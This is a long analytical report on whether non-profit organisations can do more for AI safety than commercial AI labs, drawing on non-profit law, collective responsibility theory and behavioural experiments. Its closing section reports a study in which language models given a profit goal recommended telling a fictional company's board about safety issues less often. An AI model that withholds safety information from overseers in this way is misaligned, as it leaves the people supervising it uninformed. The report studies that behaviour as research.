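# Can non-profit organisations do more for AI safety than commercial firms?

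## What it means for an organisation to work outside profit incentives

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. It includes research on making AI systems do what people intend, tests for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer networks, protection against theft and loss of control, and rules about when a developer may release a model. Much of it concerns frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Companies, charities and governments all do some of this work. People disagree about whether commercial firms or organisations that do not work for profit can do more for safety, and both sides can find support in the history of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

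OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies non-profit accountability at Tufts University, recounted in 2026 that its mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2019 OpenAI set up a commercial subsidiary to raise money, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. The charity had reported expenses of $51 million for 2018, according to tax filings cited in WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). One can read this as investors taking over a safety mission, or as a sign that gifts would never have paid for the research and that a charity without the means to build frontier models has little say in how others build them.

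A similar dispute surrounds Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021 out of concern about safety. It has investors as well as a stated public purpose, and it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) predicted that the new pressure to deliver profits would test that purpose.

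Part of the disagreement is about what the terms mean. "Non-profit" refers to a rule about money, but people often think it describes motives. "More good" has at least three meanings, and an organisation can do well on one and badly on another.

### The non-distribution constraint

A non-profit may earn a surplus, but the law forbids it to pay that surplus to the people who control it, such as its members, officers, directors or trustees. The American legal scholar Henry Hansmann based his theory of non-profits on this rule, known as the non-distribution constraint, in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). A non-profit hospital that takes in $100 million and spends $90 million may put the other $10 million into new wards, but it has no shareholders and may not pay dividends.

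The rule also does not restrict where the income comes from. Hansmann separated donative non-profits, funded mostly by gifts, from commercial ones, funded mostly by what they charge. The Salvation Army is mainly donative, though it runs thrift stores, and most non-profit hospitals are mainly commercial. A non-profit could in principle develop AI models and sell access to them.

Hansmann argued that buyers may prefer a non-profit where ordinary markets work badly. Markets work well when buyers can compare products, agree on a price and check afterwards that they got what they paid for. These conditions often fail in nursing homes, where residents may be too frail to judge their care, complain or move elsewhere, and an insurer often pays the bill. Hansmann called this contract failure. A profit-seeking owner who skimps on care can keep the savings. The managers of a non-profit cannot pay the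 savings out to themselves, so they have less reason to skimp, and buyers who know this have a reason to trust them. Hansmann accepted that non-profits might run less efficiently, but thought this assurance sometimes justified the lost efficiency.

*Rethinking the contract-failure theory*, a 2026 article in the American Business Law Journal, disputes the central step in Hansmann's theory. As an invented example, suppose skimping would save a nursing home $100,000 a year. An owner could keep all of it, while a non-profit manager could turn perhaps $20,000 of it into comforts such as a lighter workload. Hansmann's theory compares these two sums, but according to the article the non-profit manager is choosing between $20,000 and nothing, so both kinds of home will skimp. The article adds that the non-profit form costs an untrustworthy seller no more to adopt than an honest one, so buyers cannot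 treat it as a signal of quality.

The objection seems too strong. If the risk of discovery or a bad conscience deters both people as much as losing $50,000 would, the owner will still skimp and the non-profit manager will not. Theory alone cannot show how often real managers would be deterred when owners would not, so the question needs data on hospitals and nursing homes.

Other critics accept the contract-failure mechanism but doubt how widely it applies. In *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, the law professors Hwang and Lund (2025) list companies controlled by foundations or trusts in industries where buyers can easily judge the goods: Carlsberg in beer, IKEA in furniture, Hershey in sweets and the German car-parts maker Mahle, which is 99.9% owned by a foundation. Contract failure cannot explain why these firms last. Hwang and Lund argue that a purpose staff believe in can partly replace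 monitoring by shareholders. It gives managers a goal, motivates employees and gives outsiders a standard to hold the organisation to. The non-distribution constraint helps because staff believe in the purpose more readily when the organisation visibly gives up profit for it.

Ira Mark Ellman, in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* (1982), argued that Hansmann had failed to distinguish donors from customers, and that contract failure applies only to donors. Someone who donates to AI safety research is paying for a benefit to strangers and can hardly check whether they received it, whereas a company that buys access to an AI model can try it and switch to another. Hansmann's reasoning is therefore a stronger argument for safety charities funded by donations than for a non-profit developer funded by sales.

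Many of the people whom AI safety is meant to protect are not customers. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's network, the patients suffer although they never bought anything, while the model's buyer may be satisfied with it. Economists call such a harm an externality because it falls on people outside the transaction and is not reflected in the price. The non-distribution constraint, which bars a non-profit from paying its profits to those who control it, removes an owner's gain from spending too little on preventing these harms, but it gives the patients no way to refuse the product.

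### What the constraint does not restrict

Non-profits can pay high salaries, and Hwang and Lund note that many of their executives are very well paid. Managers may not take home a surplus, but they can spend it on larger offices, more staff or buying another organisation. The restriction does not apply to prestige either. A researcher at a charity may be as eager as one at a company to be first with a striking result, and a director may care more about the organisation's size than its purpose.

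Without shareholders, a non-profit lacks the people with the strongest financial reason to watch its managers. In the United States that job falls to state attorneys general, who generally lack the resources and incentive to do it closely, according to Hwang and Lund. Donors can also monitor managers, but they have their own aims. Elon Musk gave OpenAI roughly $45 million in its early years. In 2018 he said that its best course was to sell itself to Tesla, and he left its board when OpenAI refused. Hwang and Lund acknowledge that Musk's involvement may have helped keep managers to the mission, but they also describe a less flattering view, that he wanted the technology for companies he controlled.

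Rivalry is probably the most important pressure that non-profit status leaves in place for AI developers. Musk told his colleagues from the start, when OpenAI was still a charity without investors, that it would need billions of dollars to be taken seriously. Anthropic is in a comparable position in 2026, although it can pay profits to investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads the company's share-sale documents to mean that it will not slow development on its own, and that its business will lose to rivals if it fails to use AI to improve AI. A charity at the frontier would need the same chips and the same scarce researchers, and would have the same reason to fear falling behind.

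A charity can depend financially on a business even though its directors cannot take a share of the earnings. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that now appoints the board of OpenAI's commercial company, held shares and share rights in that company worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave about $41 million in grants that year, or roughly one dollar for every 4,000 it held. The amount it can eventually give away depends on how well OpenAI does commercially, and a decision to hold back a profitable model could reduce it.

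Valentinov (2006) argues in *Toward an Economic Interpretation of the Nondistribution Constraint* that once the law has removed the profit motive, people in a non-profit can pursue non-monetary aims directly through a mission, without first having to turn them into something that earns money. The argument concerns what the non-profit form makes possible. The mission might be safety, but it might equally be scientific discovery or beating a competitor whom the staff regard as reckless.

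### Legal forms, from the ordinary company to the public body

An ordinary company has the strongest profit incentive. Its directors must act in the company's best interests, which by convention means its shareholders' interests, and it may distribute any surplus to them.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is also a for-profit company and may pay dividends without limit. But under Delaware law, its directors must balance the shareholders' interests with those of people whom the company's conduct materially affects and with a public benefit named in its charter, according to a September 2026 explainer by CNA, the Singaporean broadcaster. Most large listed American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where PBCs have existed since 2013. Anthropic's charter commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". Companies outside AI with more ordinary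 aims also use the form, including Warby Parker, a listed company that sells glasses.

Another type is a company controlled by a charity or trust. Ordinary investors may own shares and take profits, but the charity chooses the board, or holds enough votes to do so, and must use that power for its own purpose. It need not own most of the company. Hwang and Lund give the example of Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker, whose foundation holds a minority of the shares but a majority of the votes. Only some owners use their power. The foundation behind the French firm Pierre Fabre has a majority stake but says it stays out of operational management.

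A charity has no owners, and the non-distribution constraint applies to it directly. A public body, such as a government institute, has no owners either. It generally relies on public money and answers to ministers or a legislature, so elections and budgets influence it in the way sales influence a company.

These forms can be combined, so their order is less tidy than it looks. The Philadelphia Inquirer is a PBC that belongs to a non-profit institute, as Ebrahim notes, and OpenAI's commercial company is a PBC controlled by a charity that owns 26% of it. Hwang and Lund argue that a PBC which sufficiently limits its shareholders' votes works much like a company under a foundation. On that view, the power to replace the directors matters more than the legal form named in the charter.

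### Form and role

Organisations differ in the work they do as well as in their legal form. Four kinds of work matter most for AI safety: developing models, researching how to make them safe, testing models that others have built, and funding any of these. The table sorts five organisations by legal form and kind of work.

| Organisation | Legal form | Main role | Other roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary company | Develops models | Researches safety |
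| Anthropic | PBC; a trust elects some of its directors | Develops models | Researches safety |
| OpenAI Group | PBC under the control of a charity | Develops models | Researches safety |
| OpenAI Foundation | Charity | Funds other organisations | Appoints OpenAI Group's board |
| UK AI Security Institute | Public body | Tests others' models | Researches safety, gives grants |

Whether Anthropic works outside profit incentives is debatable. Hwang and Lund classify it as a business controlled by its trust. Mowshowitz concludes from the 2026 filing that the founders will largely run the company through a special class of share until enough of them leave.

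All three developers in the table are commercial, and neither of the other two organisations builds frontier models. Comparing the two groups would therefore mix the effect of legal form with the effect of the work they do. If an institute that tests models behaves more cautiously than a developer, that may be because it has no release date to meet and no customers to lose. Its caution is weak evidence of how a charity would act if it had a model ready for the market and a rival about to launch.

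The OpenAI Foundation is both a funder and the body that controls a developer, and it should be judged separately in each role. As a funder, it has promised at least $1 billion for 2026. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) describes a programme on AI resilience that covers model safety and preparedness for biological threats. As the body that controls a developer, the foundation also bears some responsibility for what that developer releases, however generous its grants are. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told WTOP that people look at whether OpenAI's wealth goes to charitable ends, but that whether the product itself serves humanity is equally important.

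### Three meanings of "more good"

The claim that non-profits do more good may mean that they achieve more per dollar, that they achieve more in total, or that the world turns out better than it would have without them (their counterfactual effect).

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a charity with a budget of $5 million finds ten dangerous flaws in other organisations' models, and a company that spends $500 million on safety finds a hundred in its own. The charity finds more flaws per million dollars (2, against the company's 0.2), but the company finds more in total. If the developers' own staff would have caught nine of the charity's ten flaws before release, the charity's work has led to the discovery of only one additional flaw.

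Without the company, neither its models nor the hundred flaws in them would exist, so finding those flaws doesn't make the world safer than it would be without the company. The company might make the world safer in other ways, such as by publishing methods that other developers adopt or by winning customers from a less careful rival. It might also make the world less safe by pushing that rival to hurry.

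This report uses the counterfactual reading because the practical decisions depend on it. A donor deciding whether to found a charity, or a regulator deciding whether to let one become a company, has to compare what would happen in each case. Efficiency also matters to a donor with a fixed budget, but only if it is measured by results that would not have happened anyway. Total results are a poor basis for comparison because a large total may mostly reflect a large budget.

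Isolating the effect of legal form requires a narrower comparison of how the same people, given the same task, would have acted under different rules about who may take the surplus and who may dismiss the directors. Money and staff are harder to hold constant, because a company can sell shares and a charity cannot, and because people move between organisations. If a charity hires ten researchers from a company's safety team, it has ten more people working on safety, but the number worldwide may not increase.

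## The argument that profit weakens collective moral responsibility

Some critics of commercial AI expect the same people to take less care once shareholders have a right to the surplus. They worry that the profit motive, the aim of earning a surplus for owners to take out, makes it harder for an organisation to act on its members' moral concerns and easier for each member to leave those concerns to somebody else. This worry draws on the idea of collective moral responsibility, which is responsibility that a group has for what it does or fails to do, or that its members hold jointly.

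The sinking of the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise shows why philosophers wanted such an idea. Almost two hundred people died when it sank in 1987 on its way from Zeebrugge in Belgium to Dover. The philosopher Christian List discusses the case in *Group Responsibility* (2019), drawing on earlier work by his colleague Philip Pettit. An inquiry found that the operating company had very poor safety standards. Carelessness ran through the whole company, and each person's part in it looked small. Yet the law held no individual responsible in proportion to the harm, a shortfall that List calls a responsibility gap.

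### How a group can be responsible

The American philosopher Peter French thought that some organisations are moral agents in their own right. He distinguished a mere collection of people, such as the passengers on a bus, from an organisation whose identity goes beyond the list of its members. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005), he looked for organisations that have procedures for choosing what to do, enforce stricter standards of conduct than people face outside them, and have defined roles that give their holders certain powers. An AI lab with a release committee, a security policy and a chief executive has all of these features.

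Pettit and List set stricter conditions, under which a group is fit to be held responsible if it can judge its choices right or wrong and be guided by that judgment, has the information to make the judgment, and controls what it does. Control is the most disputed of these conditions. Pettit and List reply that control is no more mysterious in a group than in a person, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this leaves group control unexplained.

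List uses the example of a court with three judges to answer the objection that it would be simpler to hold only a group's members responsible. The same pattern could arise at an AI lab. Suppose that three directors have agreed to release a model only if it has passed its danger tests, it would be hard to steal, and the lab is ready to monitor misuse.

| | Passed its tests? | Safe from theft? | Monitoring ready? | Release it? |
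|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three directors thinks a different condition has failed, so all three oppose release. But if the board votes on the conditions one at a time, each passes by two votes to one, and the board's own rule then commits it to releasing the model. All three directors can truthfully say that they judged the release to be wrong. Whoever chose the voting procedure bears some responsibility, but the decision is hard to attribute to anyone except the board.

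Virginia Held went further in 1970 and argued that even strangers can be responsible together. Her example was a crowd that watches somebody being beaten. Perhaps no bystander could stop the attack alone, but several could together, and Held thought the crowd could be to blame for failing to organise itself. Stanley Bates replied that people who share a problem and can talk to each other are less of a random collection than Held supposed. His point applies even more to rival AI companies. They have no common procedure for deciding how fast to develop AI, but they are few and their leaders can talk directly.

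### The individualist denial

Other philosophers reject the idea of collective moral responsibility. H. D. Lewis (1948), in *Collective Responsibility*, called it barbarous and held that only individuals bear moral responsibility. He argued that if people literally share guilt, everyone is implicated in everything and the difference between better and worse conduct disappears. Lewis accepted that a teacher may sometimes have to punish a whole class because she cannot find the culprit, and that the law may proceed against a corporation as if it were one person, but he regarded these as practical devices that do not establish who is guilty. R. S. Downie later added that moral fault requires a faulty choice, and that only individuals make moral choices.

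Because many officials contribute to a government's decisions, it is difficult to say which of them is responsible for the result. Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or by blaming everyone collectively, but Thompson thought that both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each person helped to cause the outcome and whether they acted voluntarily.

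*The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit*, a chapter written against Pettit, grants him for the sake of argument that companies could be responsible, but objects to treating them that way. It argues that blaming corporations achieves nothing useful that society could not achieve by other means, and conflicts with the basic values of a liberal society.

The argument about profit does not depend on settling this dispute. Someone who agrees with Lewis can restate it as the claim that people in a profit-seeking organisation are less likely to act on their individual responsibilities. In either version, safety depends on whether moral concerns inside the organisation can change what it does.

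### Blame for past harm and duty towards future harm

Most philosophers who write about collective responsibility ask whether a group caused some harm and is to blame for it. But interest has grown in forward-looking responsibility, which concerns what a group should do to repair a harm or prevent another.

Suppose criminals steal a model and use it to attack hospitals. Whether the developer is to blame depends on whether it guarded the model carelessly. But the duty to prevent the next attack may fall on whoever is best placed to act, such as a rival company with better tools for detecting intrusions or a public institute that had no part in the theft. By the same reasoning, a charity that has never built a model may have a duty to test other organisations' models.

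AI safety is largely about harms that have not happened yet, and blame for the worst of them would come too late to be of much use. The forward-looking reading of responsibility therefore suits the argument better. It also avoids implying that profit makes companies less blameworthy, as if having shareholders were a kind of excuse. The critics fear that companies have the duty and fail to carry it out.

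### The argument in four premises

For an AI developer, the argument can be set out as follows:

1. A group bears responsibility only if moral reasons can change what it does.
2. A profit goal admits such reasons only when they affect returns.
3. Investors, managers and staff can each point to another as the one who decides.
4. A non-profit goal removes or weakens these two effects.

If all four are true, a non-profit lab should act on its responsibilities more reliably than a commercial lab in the same position.

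### Moral reasons must be able to change what a group does

The first premise has good support among defenders of group responsibility. Kenneth Silver argues that a group can be responsible without having a mind of its own, provided it is sensitive to reasons and can act on them. Kendy Hess defends a similar view. Whether a lab meets this standard depends on whether a warning from its testers can stop a launch.

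However, the first premise seems to excuse companies for ignoring moral reasons. A company might have rules that forbid its board to discuss any harm that would not reduce profits. Moral reasons could not influence this company's decisions, so by that premise it would bear no responsibility, even though it would be more dangerous than a company that listens to its testers and sometimes overrules them.

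List replies that founders and others who design an organisation can be responsible for how it behaves. He also suggests that society could require powerful organisations in high-stakes settings to show, before they receive a charter or licence, that they have procedures which make them fit to be held responsible. If the ferry company lacked such procedures, nobody should have allowed it to run ferries. The owners of the deaf company would likewise have to change its rules before it could train a frontier model.

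This saves the first premise but weakens the rest of the argument somewhat. List says that whether an organisation can be guided by moral judgments depends entirely on its design, and he includes commercial corporations among those that might be. If a company can qualify by adopting the right procedures, having shareholders does not by itself disqualify it. Defending the second premise therefore requires showing that a profit goal would stop those procedures from working.

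### A profit goal admits moral reasons only when they affect returns

Economic theory often assumes that a firm maximises its expected profit. Suppose, with invented figures, that delaying a model for three months would cost a company $100 million in profit. The delay would also cut by two percentage points the chance of an accident that does $10 billion of harm to outsiders, preventing $200 million of harm on average. If fines, lawsuits and lost customers would make the company bear a tenth of the harm, the delay would save it an average of $20 million. A company that considers only profit would therefore launch without delay, and would wait only if it expected to bear more than half of the harm. The victims' suffering would affect its decision only through what it cost the company.

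The economist Milton Friedman thought that executives should reason in roughly this way. In *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits*, a 1970 New York Times Magazine essay, he argued that an executive is an employee of the owners. An executive who reduces pollution by more than the law requires or the company's interest justifies is therefore spending the money of shareholders, customers or staff. Friedman compared this to imposing a tax and deciding how to spend it, which he considered a job for elected governments. He thought individuals could support any cause they liked with their own money and time. On his view, if the three-month delay would benefit society on balance, the law should require it, and the executive should not impose it on the owners.

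Friedman's division of labour works best when the law already covers the harm. AI developers may learn of a new danger months or years before legislators do, so executives have to decide how to respond before the law covers it. A company that cares only about returns also has a reason to lobby against the laws Friedman relies on.

However, his essay supports the critics less than they might expect. He wanted executives to respect ethical custom as well as the law, so some moral reasons would bind them even when this reduced profit. He also accepted that people may set up a corporation for a charitable purpose, such as a hospital or a school, and that its managers would then aim to provide the service. His view is therefore compatible with a non-profit AI lab whose funders want safety.

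The more serious problem for the second premise is that real companies do not behave like the firm in the model. List himself calls explanations of this kind somewhat simplistic. Managers have room to refuse profitable work they find repugnant, and some investors want them to refuse it. The directors of a public benefit corporation must consider more than financial returns. Even a firm that maximises profit may behave well if liability and customers make carelessness expensive enough.

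A weaker version of the premise still holds, which is that a profit goal rarely excludes moral reasons, but anyone who raises them must justify the cost to people entitled to a share of the profits. *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, an August 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, offers a possible example. It reports that the large developers have worked hard to help their models use the web and stay within their guardrails, but have given less priority to stopping them from flattering users and sounding confident without evidence. We would expect this if companies corrected the faults that customers dislike and tolerated the ones they enjoy. But flattery may also be harder to remove, and a charity that wanted many users would face some of the same temptation.

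### Investors, managers and staff can each point to someone else

An engineer who worries about a launch can tell herself that the executives decide. The chief executive can say he answers to the board, and the directors can say they owe the investors a return. An investor with a small stake can say he knows nothing about testing models and could not change the result of a vote.

The psychologist Albert Bandura studied how people do harm without thinking badly of themselves, and called the process moral disengagement. In displacement of responsibility, people attribute their actions to an authority's orders. In diffusion of responsibility, they share a decision or divide up the work until nobody feels responsible for the result. Bandura tested diffusion with Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson in an experiment published in 1975. Participants chose the strength of electric shocks, which they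 believed were real, to punish other people's poor decisions. Those who shared responsibility for the shocks chose stronger ones than those who were individually responsible.

The experiment supports the psychology behind the third premise, but it involved no shareholders or profit. It suggests that people restrain themselves less when they share a decision, as people do in almost every large organisation.

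There is also the philosophical objection that people are not excused just because they can blame each other. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) call claims that individual responsibility falls short in such cases "too quick". Much depends on the test for having contributed to an outcome. Suppose that five directors vote unanimously for a reckless launch and that three votes would have been enough. No director could have prevented the launch by changing their own vote, so under a test of who made the difference, none of them contributed. Under a better test, which List describes, someone contributed if their action was a necessary part of some set of actions sufficient for the result. Any three of the votes were sufficient, and each director's vote was a necessary part of such a trio, so all five contributed.

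List applies similar reasoning to people outside the boardroom. Managers can be responsible for carrying out a decision, directors and shareholders for authorising it, and founders for designing the organisation that made it, to the extent that they did so knowingly and voluntarily.

Defenders of the premise can accept all of this, because people often act on bad excuses. They can add that the people in a company who know about a problem tend not to be the ones with the authority to act on it. The engineer knows about the flaw but cannot stop the launch, while large investors may be able to replace the directors but have probably never heard of the flaw. This separation makes the excuses easier to believe, even when a philosopher could show that they fail.

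### A non-profit goal removes or weakens these effects

The fourth premise is open to doubt because people in a charity can also pass responsibility along. Suppose a donor pays a charity to test models for biological risks, and a tester notices a weakness that would help criminals break into computer networks. The tester can say that the grant does not cover it. Her director can say that the donor set the priorities, and the donor can say that she relied on the charity's experts.

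The doubt is stronger because Thompson described the problem of many hands in government, which has no shareholders. List's examples of harm by organisations include both the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which BP's drilling caused, and the Windrush scandal, in which a change to British immigration policy led to violations of many legal residents' rights. Removing investors from an organisation removes only one of the groups that could be blamed for harm.

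A good cause can make matters worse through another of Bandura's mechanisms, moral justification, in which people come to see harmful conduct as serving a worthy end. A researcher who believes her lab is saving humanity may run a dangerous experiment that she would have refused to run for profit. People at companies with a mission face this temptation too, but a charity has little besides its mission to justify what it does.

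Even so, nobody at a charity can argue that a safety measure is unaffordable because the owners are entitled to the money. If safety is the charity's stated purpose, an engineer who objects to a launch can appeal to that purpose, and her director has to answer in the same terms. The fourth premise is therefore plausible as a claim about which reasons count inside the organisation, but weak as a claim about people passing responsibility to each other.

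### Two labs that differ only in who gets the surplus

We can test the argument by comparing two imaginary labs that have the same staff, directors, computers and rivals, and have both promised to develop AI safely. One pays its surplus to shareholders and the other has to keep it. Each faces the launch decision described above. A three-month delay would cost $100 million and prevent $200 million of expected harm, $20 million of which the lab itself would bear.

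Suppose that the directors of both labs care about the other $180 million, but give it only 30% of the weight they give their own costs. It then counts as $54 million, which brings the total benefit of waiting to $74 million. The shareholders' lab would lose $100 million by waiting, so its directors launch. The charity's directors also regret losing $100 million, which would have bought more computers, but nobody had a right to keep it as profit. If they count the loss as only $60 million, they wait. The two labs therefore make different decisions even though their directors care equally about strangers.

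The result depends on the assumed numbers. If the charity's directors believe they need every dollar to keep up with their rivals, they will count the loss in full and launch too. With the weights given, the labs decide differently only if the delay would prevent between about $162 million and $270 million of expected harm. Both launch below that range and both wait above it. On this model, legal form matters in close cases, so its overall importance depends on how common those cases are.

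The critics would probably say the example is too generous to the company, because years of working for shareholders would lower the 30%. That is a psychological claim, and there are experiments on markets and moral choices. The example may also be too generous to the charity, since it assumes a charity could have paid for the same computers.

Real non-profit and commercial labs would not have the same staff either. If cautious researchers prefer to work for charities, a charity might be more careful even if its rules changed nobody's behaviour. Turning a company into a charity while keeping its staff would not reproduce this selection effect.

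### The employees' letter of July 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI firms signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". This is some evidence against the premise that working for profit lets staff leave responsibility to investors and managers. If it reliably did, so many employees would be unlikely to take a public position on the pace of their own industry.

But the letter does not refute the premise, which is about what people can do, not what all of them will do. The signatories volunteered, so readers cannot tell from their number how many colleagues saw the letter and decided that it was someone else's business. A person can also sign and then go back to training the next model, believing that the executives or the government must now act.

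Held's example of the bystanders suggests a more favourable reading. An engineer at one company can say that her refusal would change nothing, because a colleague or a rival would do the work. Engineers at several companies are in a better position once they know that they agree, and a joint letter is one way to find out. The letter could be a first step towards organising, or it could only call on others to act, like a crowd shouting that somebody ought to stop the fight. If signatories later refused particular tasks together, or a company postponed a release because they objected, that would be evidence that the letter was a first step.

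The letter also shows that the groups in the third premise overlap. AI companies often pay their staff partly in shares, and an engineer who owns shares cannot so easily shift responsibility to the investors, because she is one of them. The letter cannot show whether employees of a charity would have spoken up sooner or in greater numbers, because no non-profit frontier developer has a comparable workforce.

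### Who holds the argument today

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) make the most direct recent proposal in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They belong to the post-growth school of economics, which rejects growth in national income as a goal for wealthy countries. AI researchers call the difficulty of making AI systems act as people intend the "alignment problem". O'Neill and colleagues argue that this problem has an economic version, because an economy that pursues endless growth is unlikely to produce AI that serves human wellbeing. They want to separate AI research from the profit motive, and suggest that the core AI labs could become not-for-profit bodies with a social purpose and collective ownership.

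This is a broad version of the second premise, since their complaint is about what companies aim at. Their alternative to maximising is "satisficing", which means meeting several minimum standards at once without pushing any single goal to the extreme. A lab that worked this way could make a safety standard a condition of release, and no amount of lost revenue would then justify an early launch. That would be a real change from the calculation both imaginary labs make. But a lab could adopt such a standard, or fail to, whether it was a company or a charity.

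Since a non-profit has no owners, the proposal's "collective ownership" presumably means control by workers or the public, who might disagree about how much risk to accept. O'Neill and colleagues cite research suggesting that not-for-profit and democratically run businesses are more likely than shareholder-owned corporations to meet people's real needs and respond to environmental problems. This research is relevant, but it is not evidence about how organisations decide whether to release a dangerous model. They also see a strong case for going beyond non-profits, by nationalising AI development or giving it to an international institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory, because the technology affects everyone.

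Schneier on Security partly agrees with this diagnosis but proposes a different remedy. The essay treats the question of who benefits from AI as a problem of market incentives, and its preferred alternative is Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions built on public computers. It recommends higher taxes on companies, stronger antitrust enforcement and legal duties to people other than the majority shareholders, but it does not ask companies to become charities. Although it distrusts the profit motive, it opposes the slowdown in AI that many advocates of AI safety want.

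O'Neill and colleagues name competition and speed alongside profit as the incentives that work against safety. Converting one lab to a non-profit would not obviously change the other two, and charities can race each other as well. These pressures are hard to separate in the industry's history because they grew together. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, ChatGPT's debut in November 2022 set off a race to develop and profit from AI, and within a few months Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI.

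## Whether profit or competition does the damage

Most AI companies face three pressures that can lead a lab to neglect safety. Their owners want profits they can take out, their safety decisions often affect sales, and they want to stay ahead of competitors. Non-profit status removes only the owners' claim to the profits, so a charity can still sell products and race other labs.

Other kinds of organisation face these pressures in different combinations.

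| | Owners who can take the surplus | Trade with customers | Rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with a monopoly | Yes | Yes | No |
| The only hospital in a town, run as a non-profit | No | Yes | No |
| Two armies developing the same weapon | No | No | Yes |
| Commercial AI lab | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Charity selling access to frontier models | No | Yes | Yes |

Turning AI companies into charities would make them considerably safer if the profit motive causes most of the harm. But if competition causes most of it, the same staff would probably keep cutting corners on safety after the change, and critics who blame shareholders would be wrong about the main cause.

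### Trading in a market

In *Morals and Markets* (*Science*, 2013), the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech asked people in Germany to choose between money and the life of a mouse. The mice were healthy, but laboratories no longer needed them and would otherwise have killed them. Whenever a participant spared a mouse, the researchers paid for its care until it died naturally.

Of 124 people who decided alone, about 46% took €10 and let a mouse die. Others took part in markets. In the simplest, a seller with a mouse bargained with one buyer over how to split €20. If they agreed on a price, the mouse died. If they did not, it lived and neither of them got any of the money. About 72% of the 36 sellers were willing to trade for €10 or less, as were about 76% of the 54 sellers in larger markets of nine sellers and seven buyers.

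Everyone in the experiment could earn money by letting a mouse die, so the desire for money alone cannot explain why sellers behaved worse than people deciding alone. Falk and Szech suggested that traders share the guilt with a partner, see other people trading, and can tell themselves that somebody else would make the deal if they refused. In the larger market, nine sellers also competed for seven buyers, but chance could easily produce the gap between 72% and 76% in groups this small.

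At face value, then, the result suggests that trading does the damage, and a charity that sold access to its models would also be trading. The result also gives some support to the worry about profit, because nearly half of the people deciding alone let the mouse die for €10, with no trading partner or rival to blame. The non-distribution constraint removes that sort of temptation for owners.

Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir challenged Falk and Szech's interpretation in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2023). The original markets ran for several rounds, while the people deciding alone chose only once. Someone tempted repeatedly has more chances to give in, and may care less after the first time. To separate the effect of repetition from that of trading, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir had people outside a market decide repeatedly too. They concluded that repetition,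 not trading, had eroded moral behaviour.

A lab that releases a model every few months has to decide each time whether the tests were good enough, and so would a charity on the same schedule.

Trading may still have some effect of its own, but not one large or consistent enough to explain much about AI labs. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (2015), Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao set up laboratory markets in which the cheaper way of making a product harmed a third person. Many buyers and sellers in Switzerland chose the harmless product although it cost more, and they mostly kept doing so when the researchers added competing sellers. But in both Switzerland and China, buyers showed less concern for the third person than people did when making a similar choice outside a market.

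### Competing with other people

Christoph Huber, Anna Dreber and colleagues tested rivalry on a much larger scale in *Competition and moral behavior* (Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, 2023). They asked research teams to design experiments on whether competition changes moral behaviour, and received 95 designs. They picked 45 at random and divided 18,123 online participants among those experiments. On average, competition made people behave worse by a little under a tenth of a standard deviation. If you picked one person at random from the competitive groups and one from the others, the competitor would be the worse-behaved about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

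The results also differed between designs by more than chance would explain. Competent teams can test the same idea in reasonable ways and get different answers, which is a reason to be careful with any single experiment, including the one with the mice.

Rivalry between AI labs may matter more than these experiments suggest. Participants competed briefly, for small sums, against strangers they would never meet again, whereas an AI company may believe that losing would end its business or that the winner will shape the next century. The experiments also studied individuals and did not compare organisations with different owners, so they did not test the profit motive in the sense of a legal right to an organisation's surplus.

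### What happens when a language model has a profit goal

A more recent experiment varied the goal directly and used AI models instead of people. In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, So (2026) gave eight language models the job of financial operations assistant at Meridian, a fictional cleaning-products maker with annual revenue of $85 million. In each trial, a model read one internal document and decided, among other things, whether the board needed to know about it.

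The documents were ambiguous on purpose. In one, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that four was still below the company's threshold for telling the board. Another described a night shift with a high rate of near-accidents, which a manager said was because the shift was good at reporting them. The third was about the hazard label on a bathroom cleaner whose irritation score was on the boundary between two categories.

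So's experiment ran each document 50 times on each model under three sets of instructions, for a total of 3,600 trials. The first set gave the model its job and the company's policies. The second added that its main objective was to maximise profitability, and told it neither to escalate routine matters nor to miss serious ones. The third explained the consequences of both mistakes. The models recommended telling the board in 74.4% of trials with no profit goal, 60.5% with the second set of instructions, and 66.0% with the more balanced third set.

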